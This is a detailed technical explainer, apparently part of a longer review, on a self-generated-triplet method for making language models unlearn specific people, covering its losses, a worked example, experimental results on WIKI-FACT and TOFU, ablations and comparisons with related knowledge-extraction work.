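The drawback is that the model has to produce another triplet even when it has run out of good ones. Yamashita and colleagues print the list that one model generated about Jesus Christ. It starts with sensible facts, his religion and birthplace, but also includes (Jesus Christ, resurrection, Yes) and a triplet whose object is a list of three miracles. These triplets are looser than the links in a knowledge graph. The first relation on the list, "religion or worldview", also appears word for word in the example about Mary I, so the choice of examples probably influences which facts the model generates.

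### Checking each triplet

The forced openings produce some false triplets, so the program asks the original model to mark each triplet 1 for true or 0 for false, and keeps only those marked 1. This prompt also includes examples, only one of which is false. It gives the director of *My Neighbor Totoro* as "Steven", which is much easier to reject than a plausible mistake.

The program must keep a copy of the original model throughout to do this check, because the current model is losing the knowledge the check requires. NPO requires that copy anyway, to calculate how far each probability has fallen.

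An answer of 1 shows only that the original model accepts the triplet, which may still be false. False statements belong in the forget set too if the model makes them consistently. But the model may also accept a triplet that it would never have generated without the forced opening, and part of the training then goes toward removing a fact that the model hardly held.

### From triplets to split sentences

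Users don't normally write in triplets, so the original model turns each accepted triplet into ten natural sentences. The example sentences for the triplet about Mary I's father include "Mary I of England was the daughter of Henry VIII" and "Who is the father of Mary I of England? Henry VIII". The paper's pseudocode produces only one sentence per triplet, but the description and the example prompt both have ten.

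The program then splits each sentence immediately after the target's name. "Harry Potter defeated Voldemort" becomes the context "Harry Potter" and the attribute "defeated Voldemort". Only the attribute counts towards the loss, so the training makes the model less likely to continue "Harry Potter" with "defeated Voldemort" without directly changing the probability of the name.

The split works only if the fact comes after the name. "Voldemort lost to Harry Potter" would leave nothing to penalize, because it ends with the name. All thirty sentences in the example prompt avoid this problem by ending with the object of the triplet, but some lack the subject's full name. Six of the ten sentences about Mary I use only "Mary I" or "Queen Mary I", and one of the sentences about Finland has only the word "Finnish". A program that searches for the full name, as the pseudocode does, could not split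 these seven. Anyone rebuilding the method needs a rule for such cases, such as listing other forms of the name or asking for a new sentence.

The attribute also includes ordinary words. Splitting "The father of Mary I of England is Henry VIII" gives the attribute "is Henry VIII", so the training penalizes "is" along with the name. Eldan and Russinovich had worried about this kind of damage to ordinary language when they considered training in reverse on the Harry Potter books. The split reduces the damage by keeping the attribute short, but doesn't eliminate it.

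### The two losses

Write c for the context, a for the attribute and p for the current model's probabilities. With gradient ascent, the triplet loss is

L₁ = log p(a|c)

averaged over all the split sentences. With NPO, it is

L₁ = (2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r = p(a|c) / p₀(a|c)

and p₀ is the original model's probability. These are the gradient ascent and NPO objectives with the target's name as the prompt and the attribute as the text to forget.

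The sentence loss applies the same two objectives to the stored descriptions. If s is a description, the gradient ascent form is

L₂ = log p(s)

and the NPO form is the one above with r = p(s) / p₀(s). The program makes no split here. Since the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities,

log p(s) = log p(w₁) + log p(w₂|w₁) + log p(w₃|w₁, w₂) + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of the description. Every token counts, including the target's name. When the name comes up again later in a description, it follows facts about the person, which is the situation that node unlearning is about. So L₁ works mainly on edges, the facts that follow the name, while L₂ also works on the node, the name that follows the facts. The price of L₂ is that it penalizes every "the" and "was" in the description too.

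If each description is treated as one long text, NPO slows down sooner for L₂ than for L₁. Suppose that every token in a text keeps 99% of its original probability. For a four-token attribute, r = 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96, and with β = 1 the weight on the gradient, 2r/(1 + r), is about 0.98. For a 200-token description, r = 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, and the weight drops to about 0.24. L₂ may therefore need a smaller β than L₁. With β = 0.1, the weight for the description would be about 0.90.

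In each round, the program takes one step on each loss. If θ stands for the weights and λ for the learning rate, which sets the size of a step, the two updates are

θ ← θ − λ∇L₁

θ ← θ − λ∇L₂

The program calculates the second gradient after the first update has changed the weights, so this isn't exactly the same as minimizing L₁ + L₂, but the difference is slight when the steps are small.

Neither loss has a retain term, which is surprising because Zhang and colleagues found that such a term helped with both forgetting and keeping other knowledge. Omitting it makes the method easier to use, because nobody has to decide what a retain set should contain. But nothing in the training directly protects the model's other knowledge, so the method relies on narrow forget texts, small steps and stopping in time.

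### One round with an invented person

In this invented example, Marta Oskelund is a glaciologist whom the model learned about in its original training. All the probabilities are also made up.

The program first prompts the original model to describe Marta Oskelund and stores the answer: "Marta Oskelund is a Norwegian glaciologist. The book *Blue Ice* made Marta Oskelund famous."

It then asks the current model for triplets. In the first round the current model is still identical to the original. It writes three lines before it reaches the token limit, and the original model checks them:

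| Triplet | Original model's answer |
|---|---|
| (Marta Oskelund, occupation, glaciologist) | 1 |
| (Marta Oskelund, place of birth, Tromsø) | 1 |
| (Marta Oskelund, spouse, Roald Amundsen) | 0 |

The program drops the triplet about the marriage to Amundsen and has the original model write ten sentences for each of the other two. One sentence is "Marta Oskelund was born in Tromsø", which the program splits after "Oskelund".

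Suppose that each word of "was born in Tromsø" is one token, and that the model gives the four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. The attribute's probability is their product, 0.18, so with gradient ascent this sentence contributes log 0.18 ≈ −1.71 to L₁. The program then takes a step that lowers L₁. Suppose this step, which is far larger than a real one, changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.375. Their product is now 0.108, and the sentence's contribution falls to log 0.108 ≈ −2.23.

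If NPO had made the same change, r would be 0.108/0.18 = 0.6. With β = 1, the loss would have fallen from 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39 to 2 log 1.6 ≈ 0.94, and the weight on the next update would be 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. Under either objective, "Tromsø" may still be the most likely birthplace, with a probability of 0.375, so one round is not enough.

The next step is on L₂. In the stored description, the second "Marta Oskelund" follows "The book *Blue Ice* made". Suppose the step lowers the probability of her name there from 0.3 to 0.2. This is the only part of the round that directly makes the model less likely to name her when given a fact about her. The step also lowers the probability of "famous", a word that didn't need to be suppressed and that the model might need elsewhere.

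At the start of the second round, the program prompts the current model for triplets again. In the first round, the most probable relation on the second line was "place of birth", at 0.5, ahead of "employer" at 0.3. After the two steps, "place of birth" has fallen to 0.3 and "employer" has risen to 0.35. Greedy decoding therefore produces (Marta Oskelund, employer, University of Bergen), which was missing from the first list. The original model outputs 1 for this triplet, and the program adds it to the forget set.

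### New triplets every round, the same descriptions throughout

Greedy decoding gives the same list every time unless the weights change. If the program generated the triplets only once, at the beginning, the forget set would be limited to the facts the model produced first. By generating them again after every change to the weights, the program can reach facts that stronger ones had kept off the list, and it can penalize any fact that persists. The real list about Jesus Christ seems to follow this pattern, since its later entries include facts only loosely related to him, such as that the Bible has been translated into more than 600 languages.

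The program trains the model against sentences, though, and checks which facts remain by asking it for triplets. If training makes "was born in Tromsø" less probable, the birthplace may still appear in the list of triplets. If it disappears, that suggests the training has affected more than one way of stating the fact, but other questions could still bring it out.

The program also uses the original model to check regenerated triplets. A partly unlearned model might start generating the made-up claim that Oskelund comes from Oslo. If the original model outputs 0 for that claim, the program ignores it, so the triplet loss still targets facts the original model had learned.

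The descriptions have no such check, which is one good reason to keep them fixed. Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned model described Harry Potter as a British actor. If the NTT program kept generating new descriptions, it could penalize false ones like that, which were never part of the original model's knowledge. Yamashita and colleagues say they fix the descriptions for stability. They also use greedy decoding to get statements in which the original model has high confidence.

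They ask for explanations repeatedly to get broader descriptions. Anyone reimplementing this step has to be careful, because greedy decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt. One solution would be to keep the earlier answers in the prompt and ask the model to add to them.

Regenerating the triplets makes each round take more computation than ordinary unlearning on a fixed forget set. If the original model accepts 20 triplets, it must generate 200 sentences before the program can take a step on L₁. A single request about one person still takes far less computation than retraining, but the computation would add up for a company that received thousands of requests.

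### A learning rate that rises

Training programs usually lower the learning rate as they go along, so that the last steps are small. Zhang and colleagues, for example, ran their unlearning for ten epochs, raising the rate during the first and lowering it steadily over the other nine. Yamashita and colleagues do the opposite and raise it throughout. In epoch t, which here means round t, the learning rate is

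λ_t = λ_min + ½(λ_max − λ_min)(1 − cos(πt/T))

The rate starts at λ_min when t = 0, where the cosine is 1, and reaches λ_max when t = T, where the cosine is −1. It rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again.

For Mistral-7B, one of the small open models tested, λ_min is 4 × 10⁻⁷ and λ_max is 4 × 10⁻⁵. T is 200, but the experiments ran for at most 50 rounds, so they used only the first quarter of the curve. The rate is about 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ in round 10, 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ in round 25 and 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ in round 50. The round 50 rate is more than fifteen times the starting value but less than a sixth of λ_max. For the other three models, including Llama3.1-8B, both limits are 2.5 times as high.

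Yamashita and colleagues say the large T controls how quickly the rate increases early on. Small early steps probably suit a method that depends on the model's own output. If the first few updates damaged the model too badly, it could no longer list the remaining facts, which the triplet loss needs.

Later steps are more dangerous because gradient ascent already pushes harder on a text as its probability falls, and a rising learning rate makes those steps larger still. When the program stops therefore matters a great deal. Yamashita and colleagues tested the model every five rounds and reported the results from the earliest test at which it answered none of the node or edge questions correctly. Someone who starts with only a name doesn't have those questions, but they could write their own or stop when the current model produces no more triplets that the original model accepts. The researchers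 used the latter rule for a version that used L₁ alone. It gives weaker evidence that the concept is gone, however, because it shows only that one way of asking no longer works.

### Prompting with a list of relations

Even with regeneration, the model decides which relations to write about. Yamashita and colleagues also tried a variant that takes this decision away from it. Instead of starting each line with only the target's name, the program works through a list of relations and adds one to each line:

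(Marta Oskelund, place of birth,

(Marta Oskelund, occupation,

The model now has to supply only the object. The original model then checks the result, and the rest of the method stays the same. In the example above, the program would have prompted the model for Oskelund's employer in the first round, without waiting for her birthplace to become less probable.

The list of relations comes from PARAREL, a dataset that other researchers built to test whether language models answer consistently when a question is reworded. It has 38 relations, such as place of birth and occupation, and 328 sentence patterns that express them. The program goes through the relations whether or not the model has learned the answers. A model that has no information about whom Oskelund married will still write a name after "spouse", so the program relies on the check to remove guesses.

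The variant finds more facts, but someone has to write the list beforehand, which Yamashita and colleagues concede may not be feasible in practice. It was easy in their main experiment because they used PARAREL's relations for both the list and the test facts, so the prompts covered the same kinds of fact as the test. A person who wants a model to forget them may care about an illness or a criminal accusation, and a general list of relations could easily miss both. Adding them would require the person to disclose what they want forgotten, although they would not need to supply any documents.

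### Facts that end with the target's name

The method generates only triplets that have the target as their subject, because the program starts every line with the target's name. A triplet with the target as its object, such as (J. K. Rowling, created, Harry Potter), fits the definition but can never appear on the list. Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge this and say that putting the target first keeps the prompt simple. A language model writes from left to right, so it is easier for a program to force a line to begin with a name than to end with one.

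The method already closes part of this gap, since the model can also write the reversed triplet (Harry Potter, creator, J. K. Rowling), and the stored descriptions may mention Rowling too. But the triplet loss would then penalize "J. K. Rowling" after "Harry Potter". If a user asks which wizard Rowling created, that penalty doesn't necessarily make the answer "Harry Potter" less likely.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that the direction matters. It compares how well models recall facts when a question follows the direction in which they probably learned the fact and when it reverses that direction. All but one of the models did worse on the reversed questions. GPT-5, for example, recalled 82.9 percent of the facts in the direct form and 74 percent in reverse. When the models could choose from several answers, the reversed questions were no harder than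 the direct ones. The models apparently had the connection in both directions but could use it more easily in one. None of these models had undergone unlearning, but the result makes it risky to assume that blocking a fact in one direction also blocks it in the other.

This matters for real requests because the most damaging fact about a person may have something else as its subject. For example, a model might have learned about a fraud case in which the person was a suspect. If the name appeared mostly at the end of sentences about the case in the training text, a list of facts that starts with the name could miss the connection, while a question about the case would reveal it.

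A later method also generates its own forget set but works in the opposite direction. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the model write questions whose answer is the target, such as "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" for Taylor Swift. The loss covers only the answer, so training makes her name less probable after a fact about her. To find the facts, they query the model repeatedly and keep names and other items that appear in a large enough share of its answers, instead of using the original model's 1 or 0 to filter them. They then ask the model about those items, which can lead to facts that a first description leaves out.

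Li and colleagues also generate questions about the target's neighbours, such as one whose answer is Ed Sheeran, and train the model to keep answering them. This protects nearby knowledge, which the NTT losses don't do. The loss on their forget questions, though, never directly penalizes "released Blank Space" after "Taylor Swift", so the model's answers about a named person can change only as a side effect.

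## The method's own experiments

Yamashita and colleagues tested the triplet method in both directions, from facts to the target's name and from the name to facts. They removed one person per run, then asked the unlearned model about that person and about people it was supposed to remember. For the 2024 workshop version, the NTT group had used a dataset made from Wikipedia and had a language model judge the results. The 2025 tests are easier to grade because every question is a fill-in-the-blank with a known answer.

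### Thirty real people and twenty invented ones

The group built a dataset called WIKI-FACT, which covers 60 real people, and used 30 of them as targets. Each entry contains the person's full Wikipedia article, with every mention of their name masked, and a list of facts from Wikidata, a public database of triplets. For example, the entry for the jazz musician Gilad Atzmon includes a paragraph, with his name masked, about how he took up the saxophone in earnest after a climbing accident. The facts include his place of birth (Tel Aviv) and his field of work (music).

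For NodeAcc, the model reads a masked passage and must supply the missing name. This is a demanding test of node unlearning because a paragraph usually contains several clues to the name. An older dataset, T-REx, also pairs Wikipedia text with Wikidata facts, but most of its passages are only one sentence long.

For EdgeAcc, a program puts a Wikidata fact into one of PARAREL's sentence patterns, such as "X was born in Y", and hides the object. Both scores count only the questions the original model answered correctly, so the original model scores 100 percent. A score of 84 percent on facts about other people means the model now gets 16 percent of those questions wrong.

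The researchers picked 20 other people at random for the models to remember. They also averaged scores on seven standard benchmarks of language, common sense and science into a general score. The original Mistral-7B scores 62.2% and the original Llama3.1-8B scores 57.6%.

The researchers used TOFU for the experiments on invented people. They fine-tuned each model on 20 of its fictitious authors, removed each author in turn, and tested what the model retained about the other 19. For the name test, they joined the 20 answers about an author in groups of four to make five passages. For the fact test, GPT-4 turned the question-answer pairs into 20 triplets.

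The experiments compare the triplet method with three others. The first leaves the weights unchanged and uses a prompt that instructs the model to answer as if it had never known about the person and not to tell anyone that it has unlearned anything. The other two are gradient ascent and NPO on the dataset's own texts, either the Wikipedia articles or the TOFU passages.

### Results on real people

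In this table and the next, a good method has low scores in the two target columns and high scores in the other three.

| Model and method | NodeAcc, target | EdgeAcc, target | NodeAcc, others | EdgeAcc, others | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: instruction | 22.6 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 84.4 | 59.8 |
| Mistral: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 12.4 | 45.0 |
| Mistral: NPO | 0.0 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 31.4 | 57.1 |
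| Mistral: triplets, gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| Mistral: triplets, NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 68.9 | 84.5 | 59.9 |
| Llama: instruction | 33.5 | 86.1 | 31.0 | 87.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.6 | 20.6 | 43.0 |
| Llama: NPO | 3.7 | 19.8 | 18.7 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| Llama: triplets, gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.3 | 70.3 | 55.1 |
| Llama: triplets, NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 76.8 | 55.4 |

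On Mistral, gradient ascent on the Wikipedia article and the triplet method both brought the target's scores to 0. But after gradient ascent on the article, the model could answer only 12.4 percent of questions about other people, against 84.0 percent after the triplet method. The researchers' training plots show that this happens because plain gradient ascent lowers the target's EdgeAcc slowly, and other people's scores fall along with it. By the time the last fact about the target is gone, most facts about everyone else are too. With the triplet method, the target's facts disappear quickly, and other people's scores fall much less.

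Removing a single person from Llama also damaged its knowledge of other people. It could no longer name them in about half of the passages where it used to succeed, and it lost 23 to 30 percent of the facts about them. These people were picked at random, and most of them presumably had nothing to do with the target. Yamashita and colleagues list damage to other knowledge as their method's first limitation, but they also describe the method as preserving unrelated knowledge, which is generous given the Llama results.

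The instruction did little to hide facts about the target, the person Mistral was supposed to show no knowledge of. The model still supplied 80.4 percent of them, hardly less than for anyone else. It named the target less often, but it named everyone else less often too.

In an appendix, the researchers tried the gradient ascent version on two more models. On Gemma2-9B, it reached 0 on both target scores and kept 76.3 percent of other people's names and 83.8 percent of their facts. On Qwen2.5-7B, it left an EdgeAcc of 2.94 percent for the targets, so some facts survived up to 50 rounds of training, and it kept only 48.7 percent of other people's names and 67.6 percent of their facts. Gradient ascent on the Wikipedia articles reached 0 on Qwen but kept only about 11 percent of each. The results therefore depend heavily on the model, and Mistral, which the main text uses for its plots, is one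 of the two models on which the method looks best.

### Results on invented authors

Before unlearning, the fine-tuned Mistral had a general score of 62.6 and Llama 60.4.

| Model and method | NodeAcc, target | EdgeAcc, target | NodeAcc, others | EdgeAcc, others | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: instruction | 0.0 | 18.9 | 0.0 | 18.9 | 58.8 |
| Mistral: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 67.9 | 60.0 |
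| Mistral: NPO | 0.0 | 5.4 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 62.4 |
| Mistral: triplets, gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 72.2 | 69.4 | 61.5 |
| Mistral: triplets, NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 83.5 | 62.9 |
| Llama: instruction | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 59.5 |
| Llama: gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama: NPO | 0.0 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 57.7 |
| Llama: triplets, gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.6 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
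| Llama: triplets, NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 | 70.2 | 60.2 |

Telling a model to forget one author apparently stopped it from naming any author, since it never named the target or the others. The fact scores for the target and for the others are also the same to the decimal on both models, which is probably no coincidence. The fine-tuning covered only 20 authors, so the 19 others in each run were presumably the rest of that group. Over all the runs, both averages then cover the same 20 authors, and they come out equal if it makes no difference whose name is in the instruction.

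The triplet method again reached 0 for the targets on both models, with less damage than its competitors, but its lead was uneven. On Mistral, its gradient ascent version kept 69.4 percent of the facts about other authors, barely more than the 67.9 percent kept by plain gradient ascent. The gap was much wider for the names, at 72.2 against 38.9 percent. On Llama, plain gradient ascent destroyed nearly everything that the model had learned about the other authors, even though the texts were short. The length of the Wikipedia articles therefore doesn't explain most of the damage it did in the experiments on real people.

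The name scores on TOFU also seem to rest on few questions. There are at most five passages per author, and only those that the original model got right count. Mistral's scores of 38.9, 66.7 and 72.2 percent match 7/18, 12/18 and 13/18 after rounding. If the denominators are that small, the scores of 66.7 and 72.2 percent differ by only one answer.

### What each loss contributes

Yamashita and colleagues ran an ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what that part was doing. They ran each loss alone on the real people, using gradient ascent.

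| Model and loss | NodeAcc, target | EdgeAcc, target | NodeAcc, others | EdgeAcc, others | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: triplets only | 80.1 | 23.9 | 83.5 | 95.9 | 61.3 |
| Mistral: descriptions only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 17.0 | 33.1 | 51.0 |
| Mistral: both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 69.8 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| Llama: triplets only | 55.3 | 37.6 | 72.0 | 92.4 | 57.6 |
| Llama: descriptions only | 0.0 | 4.0 | 30.2 | 54.8 | 55.5 |
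| Llama: both | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.3 | 70.3 | 55.1 |

With the triplet loss alone, Mistral still named the target in 80.1 percent of the passages, as expected, since that loss never penalizes the name. Mistral could also still fill in 23.9 percent of the facts it used to know about the person (its EdgeAcc), and Llama more than a third, even though these runs ended when the model had no acceptable triplets left to list.

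The sentence loss alone removed every name and nearly every fact, but Mistral kept only a third of the facts about other people and a sixth of their names. Yamashita and colleagues explain that this loss is poor at suppressing individual facts, so it needs more updates, and each update does more damage elsewhere. The triplet loss removes the facts sooner, so training can stop earlier. It worked even though the generated triplets covered fewer than half of the test facts.

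The ablation also helps explain why the full method beats gradient ascent on a Wikipedia article. The sentence loss is also gradient ascent on whole texts, but it uses descriptions that the model wrote. Replacing the article with those descriptions raised the score for other people's facts from 12.4 to 33.1 percent on Mistral, and adding triplets raised it to 84.0. On Llama, the same two changes raised it from 20.6 to 54.8 and then to 70.3. Most of the gain therefore came from the triplets on Mistral and from the self-written descriptions on Llama. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the descriptions on Llama, where they left 4 percent of the target's facts in place. The articles may also be longer than the descriptions, and the experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of authorship.

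### Proper nouns go first

Plain gradient ascent removed names more easily than facts. One likely reason is that facts about a person are spread over many kinds of relation, such as birthplace, occupation and citizenship. Yamashita and colleagues considered another possible reason, which is that a target's name is a proper noun, while many facts about a person end in a common noun, such as an occupation.

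The researchers applied one gradient ascent update on sentences from WIKI-FACT (the results caption gives TOFU instead) and measured how much the loss rose for individual masked words. They used only words that occurred once in the sentence and belonged to a fact about the person, which excluded the person's own name. On Mistral, the loss rose by an average of 0.037 for proper nouns and 0.016 for common nouns. Since the loss is −log p, a typical proper noun lost about 3.6 percent of its probability and a typical common noun about 1.6 percent. On Llama, the increases were 0.0093 and 0.0040. The difference between proper and common nouns is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level on both models, with p-values of 0.042 and 0.015.

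The two groups overlap a lot despite their different averages. For proper nouns on Mistral, the standard deviation is 0.085, more than twice the average, so many common nouns must have moved further than many proper nouns. The difference in averages may also come from how predictable the words are rather than from their grammatical category. Gradient ascent pushes harder on a word to which the model gives a lower probability, and a model may well give "Tel Aviv" a lower probability than "music". The researchers don't report comparing words that started with equal probability, so their results don't rule this out.

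If the pattern is real, it is a problem for privacy, because diagnoses and criminal accusations often consist of common nouns and are among the facts people most want removed from a model.

### A zero that decides when training stops

Yamashita and colleagues reported the earliest test at which both scores were 0, so they used the same questions to decide when to stop training and to measure the result. The zeros in the tables therefore show that the method can reach 0 on those questions within 50 rounds, but not how the model would do on other questions about the same person. One could test this by using half of the questions to decide when to stop and reporting the score on the other half.

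Stopping at the first score of zero also selects a model that has only just passed. The scores are based on the model's output, so a fact counts as forgotten once some other answer becomes more likely, even if the right one is a close second. The columns for other people are more informative because they show how much damage each method had done by the time the model stopped answering the target questions correctly.

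In a sister paper, *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) ran gradient ascent and NPO on 100 people from RWKU with the opposite stopping rule, keeping the last checkpoint before the score on other knowledge had fallen by more than 10 percent. Llama3.1-8B answered 81.1 percent of the questions about the targets at the start, 69.1 percent after gradient ascent on texts about them, and 69.3 percent after NPO. Gradient ascent with WIKI-FACT had brought the same model to 0. The people and the questions differ, but the stopping rule probably accounts for most of the gap, since Yamashita, Ito and colleagues say that pushing the targets' scores lower would have caused a substantial drop elsewhere.

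They did not test the triplet method, so its score under that rule is unknown. It would probably do better than plain gradient ascent, because its damage builds up more slowly, but it is unlikely to reach 0. In the main experiment on Mistral, the model had lost 16 percent of its facts about other people and 30 percent of their names by the time the method reached 0. A 10 percent limit would have stopped it earlier for at least some targets, when the model still answered at least one question about the target correctly.

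### Strangers, blanks and small models

Picking the other people at random makes the test of retained knowledge easy. If a model has to forget Taylor Swift, the knowledge most at risk is about the musicians and places connected with her, and a random person from Wikipedia is unlikely to be one of them. Li and colleagues tested closely related knowledge for eight people from RWKU. When they trained Llama-2-7B with NPO on questions it had generated about the targets, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.678 to 0.330. On the related knowledge, it fell nearly as far, from 0.690 to 0.404. Like the triplet method, that run had no retain term, so the WIKI-FACT scores for other people probably overstate how much knowledge close to the target survives.

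The questions are also narrow. A pattern like "X was born in Y" closely resembles the sentences that the triplet loss trains against, so EdgeAcc partly tests whether the model has lost a phrasing rather than the fact. The name test is better here because the triplet method never trained on the Wikipedia passages. Other studies use more varied questions. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026), for example, adds direct questions and adversarial prompts to the fill-in-the-blank ones. It also tests removing several people from the same model in sequence. This matters because a company would receive many removal requests, and a model that loses half of its names for unrelated people after one removal may have few left after ten.

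Yamashita and colleagues did not test whether the removed facts would come back, for example after brief retraining on related text, which Lynch and colleagues had tried on the Harry Potter model in 2024.

All four models have between 7 and 9 billion weights. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) later used models with 27 and 31 billion in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, and also checked whether a model could work out a removed fact from related ones. For example, a model that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still be able to infer it from who their parents are. Larger models probably store more facts about each person and reason better, which would make such inferences more likely, but they might also write better triplets.

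The competing methods were weak as well. Gradient ascent and NPO ran without the retain term that Zhang and colleagues had found so useful, so the experiments don't compare the triplet method with what a careful engineer would use. Yamashita and colleagues also describe a search over the number of training rounds but not over learning rates, and there is no particular reason to expect their rising schedule to suit the other methods.

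### No replication so far

No other group appears to have rerun these experiments. The two later methods closest to this one, from Li and colleagues and from Kim and colleagues, also extract a forget set from the model, but neither paper includes the NTT method in its comparisons. Their results still help check the zeros, because both groups set training lengths in advance. Kim and colleagues also work with triplets, which they turn into questions. When they removed 20 TOFU authors, the overlap between the model's answers about those authors and the reference answers fell from 0.979 to 0.374 with gradient ascent and to 0.488 with NPO. Some of the remaining overlap is harmless, since a wrong answer can share ordinary words with the right one, but neither group reports anything close to complete forgetting.

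Kim and colleagues also ran everything three times with different random seeds and reported the spread, which Yamashita and colleagues did not. The spread can be large. For one rival forget set in their comparison, the overlap score on authors the model was meant to remember averaged 0.380 with a standard deviation of 0.195. Averaging over 30 people, as in the WIKI-FACT experiments, evens out some of that noise. The gap between 12.4 and 84.0 percent is far too wide to plausibly be due to chance, but the small differences between the gradient ascent and NPO versions of the triplet method could easily be noise.

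## Audits of the facts a model generates about a target

A self-generated forget set can leave out facts the model could still give and include statements the model never learned. Omissions lower triplet coverage, which is the share of the test facts known to the original model that appear among the generated triplets. Triplet precision is the share of the generated triplets that are true. Researchers who were not studying unlearning had already encountered both problems when they tried to list what language models know.

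### Reading facts out of language models

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill the gap in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". Some wordings worked better than others, so the researchers described their scores as a lower bound on what a model knows. The models did very badly on some relations, particularly those where a subject can have several objects and an object can have several subjects. Many facts about people, such as the languages they speak, have this form.

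Such a test can find only the facts that someone thought to ask about. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) therefore let the model choose the facts. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for triplets about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then for triplets about the people, places and things in its answers, and continued for ten layers. This produced 101 million triplets and cost about 3,500 dollars. To estimate how many were true, they had another model compare a sample of 1,000 with web search results. The search results confirmed 31 percent, contradicted 7 percent and left 61 percent plausible but unconfirmed.

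A later list of 100 million triplets, from the larger GPT-4.1, was more accurate. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* that 75 percent of it is true. They also checked triplets by hand until they found 50 that they could not verify. Of these, 32 attached a wrong object to a real subject, the same kind of error that occurs when a model defames someone.

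The list had large gaps too. Only 16 percent of the marriages were listed for both spouses. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the missing entry in 100 marriages, and it gave the right name in 9 cases, no name in 13 and a wrong name in the other 78. They also searched the list for sensitive data and found almost no contact details, but they warn that this does not guarantee privacy. An attacker trying to extract an address would not ask for a general list of facts.

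The lists also change from run to run. For *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) ran the same extraction about ancient Babylon ten times on GPT-4.1-mini, with temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. One run gave 14 triplets about King Hammurabi and another gave 40. On average, only about a third of the entities found in either of two runs appeared in both under exactly the same name. Many of the others were the same entities under different names, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk".

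Newer programs deal with such variants during the extraction. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) presents 38.4 million triplets about 1.6 million entities that a program of this type produced. Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) have since turned the program into a website, *GPTKB Studio*, where anyone can extract a model's facts on a chosen topic. It gives the model a short description along with each name, so that Paris the city doesn't get mixed up with Paris the Trojan prince. The NTT prompts contain only a name. That is enough for Harry Potter, but if someone called John Smith made a request, the prompts could produce facts about a dozen people, and the training would then suppress all of those facts.

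### Coverage and precision of the NTT triplets

Yamashita and colleagues audited the triplets from their experiments on removing knowledge of real people. They compared the default method with two variants, one that prompts the model with a list of relations and one that uses GPT-4o, rather than the original model, to check the triplets. Every version brought both target scores to 0, so the versions differ in what the models kept. The figures are percentages, and a dash marks a figure the researchers did not report.

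| Model and version | Coverage | Precision | NodeAcc, others | EdgeAcc, others | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral: default | 38.0 | 68.6 | 69.8 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| Mistral: relation list | 88.0 | – | 74.2 | 89.1 | 60.6 |
| Mistral: GPT-4o as checker | – | 96.2 | 63.8 | 78.9 | 59.8 |
| Llama: default | 42.6 | 54.9 | 49.3 | 70.3 | 55.1 |
| Llama: relation list | 87.1 | – | 66.9 | 85.7 | 57.6 |
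| Llama: GPT-4o as checker | – | 96.7 | 61.8 | 83.1 | 56.7 |

With the default settings, more than half of the test facts that each model knew were missing from the list it generated, but the models stopped giving those facts too. The stored descriptions of the target probably removed some of them, and general damage to the models may explain the loss of others, particularly in Llama.

The relation list more than doubled the coverage and preserved more of the models' other knowledge. The gain was largest on Llama, whose general score was the same as before unlearning. This is probably because training stops once the model fails every question about the target. If most of the facts are on the list from the start, the model presumably reaches that point in fewer rounds, and each round damages some of its other knowledge.

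The 88 percent coverage overstates how complete the list is, though, because the list and the test facts share the same relations from PARAREL. The figure shows that a model usually gives a fact when the prompt names the right relation. A fact that fits none of those relations is missing from both the list and the test, so it doesn't lower the score.

The researchers measured precision by asking GPT-4 whether each triplet was correct. Their definition covers all the triplets generated during unlearning, but the scores almost certainly describe only those that passed the check, since a better checker could hardly have raised the scores so much otherwise. If so, 31 percent of the triplets that Mistral accepted were false, as were 45 percent of those that Llama accepted. Precision was about 96 percent with GPT-4o as the checker, but part of that score may only reflect agreement between GPT-4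 and GPT-4o, which are closely related and probably share some errors.

With cleaner triplets, Llama kept 83.1 percent of the facts about other people, up from 70.3, and many more of their names. Mistral, however, kept less than before on both measures. Yamashita and colleagues conclude that precision matters up to a reasonable level, after which coverage matters more. This fits the numbers, but it rests on two models and, as far as they report, one run of each version, so Mistral's drop of five or six points could be noise. They also did not try the relation list and the GPT-4o check together to see whether the benefits add up.

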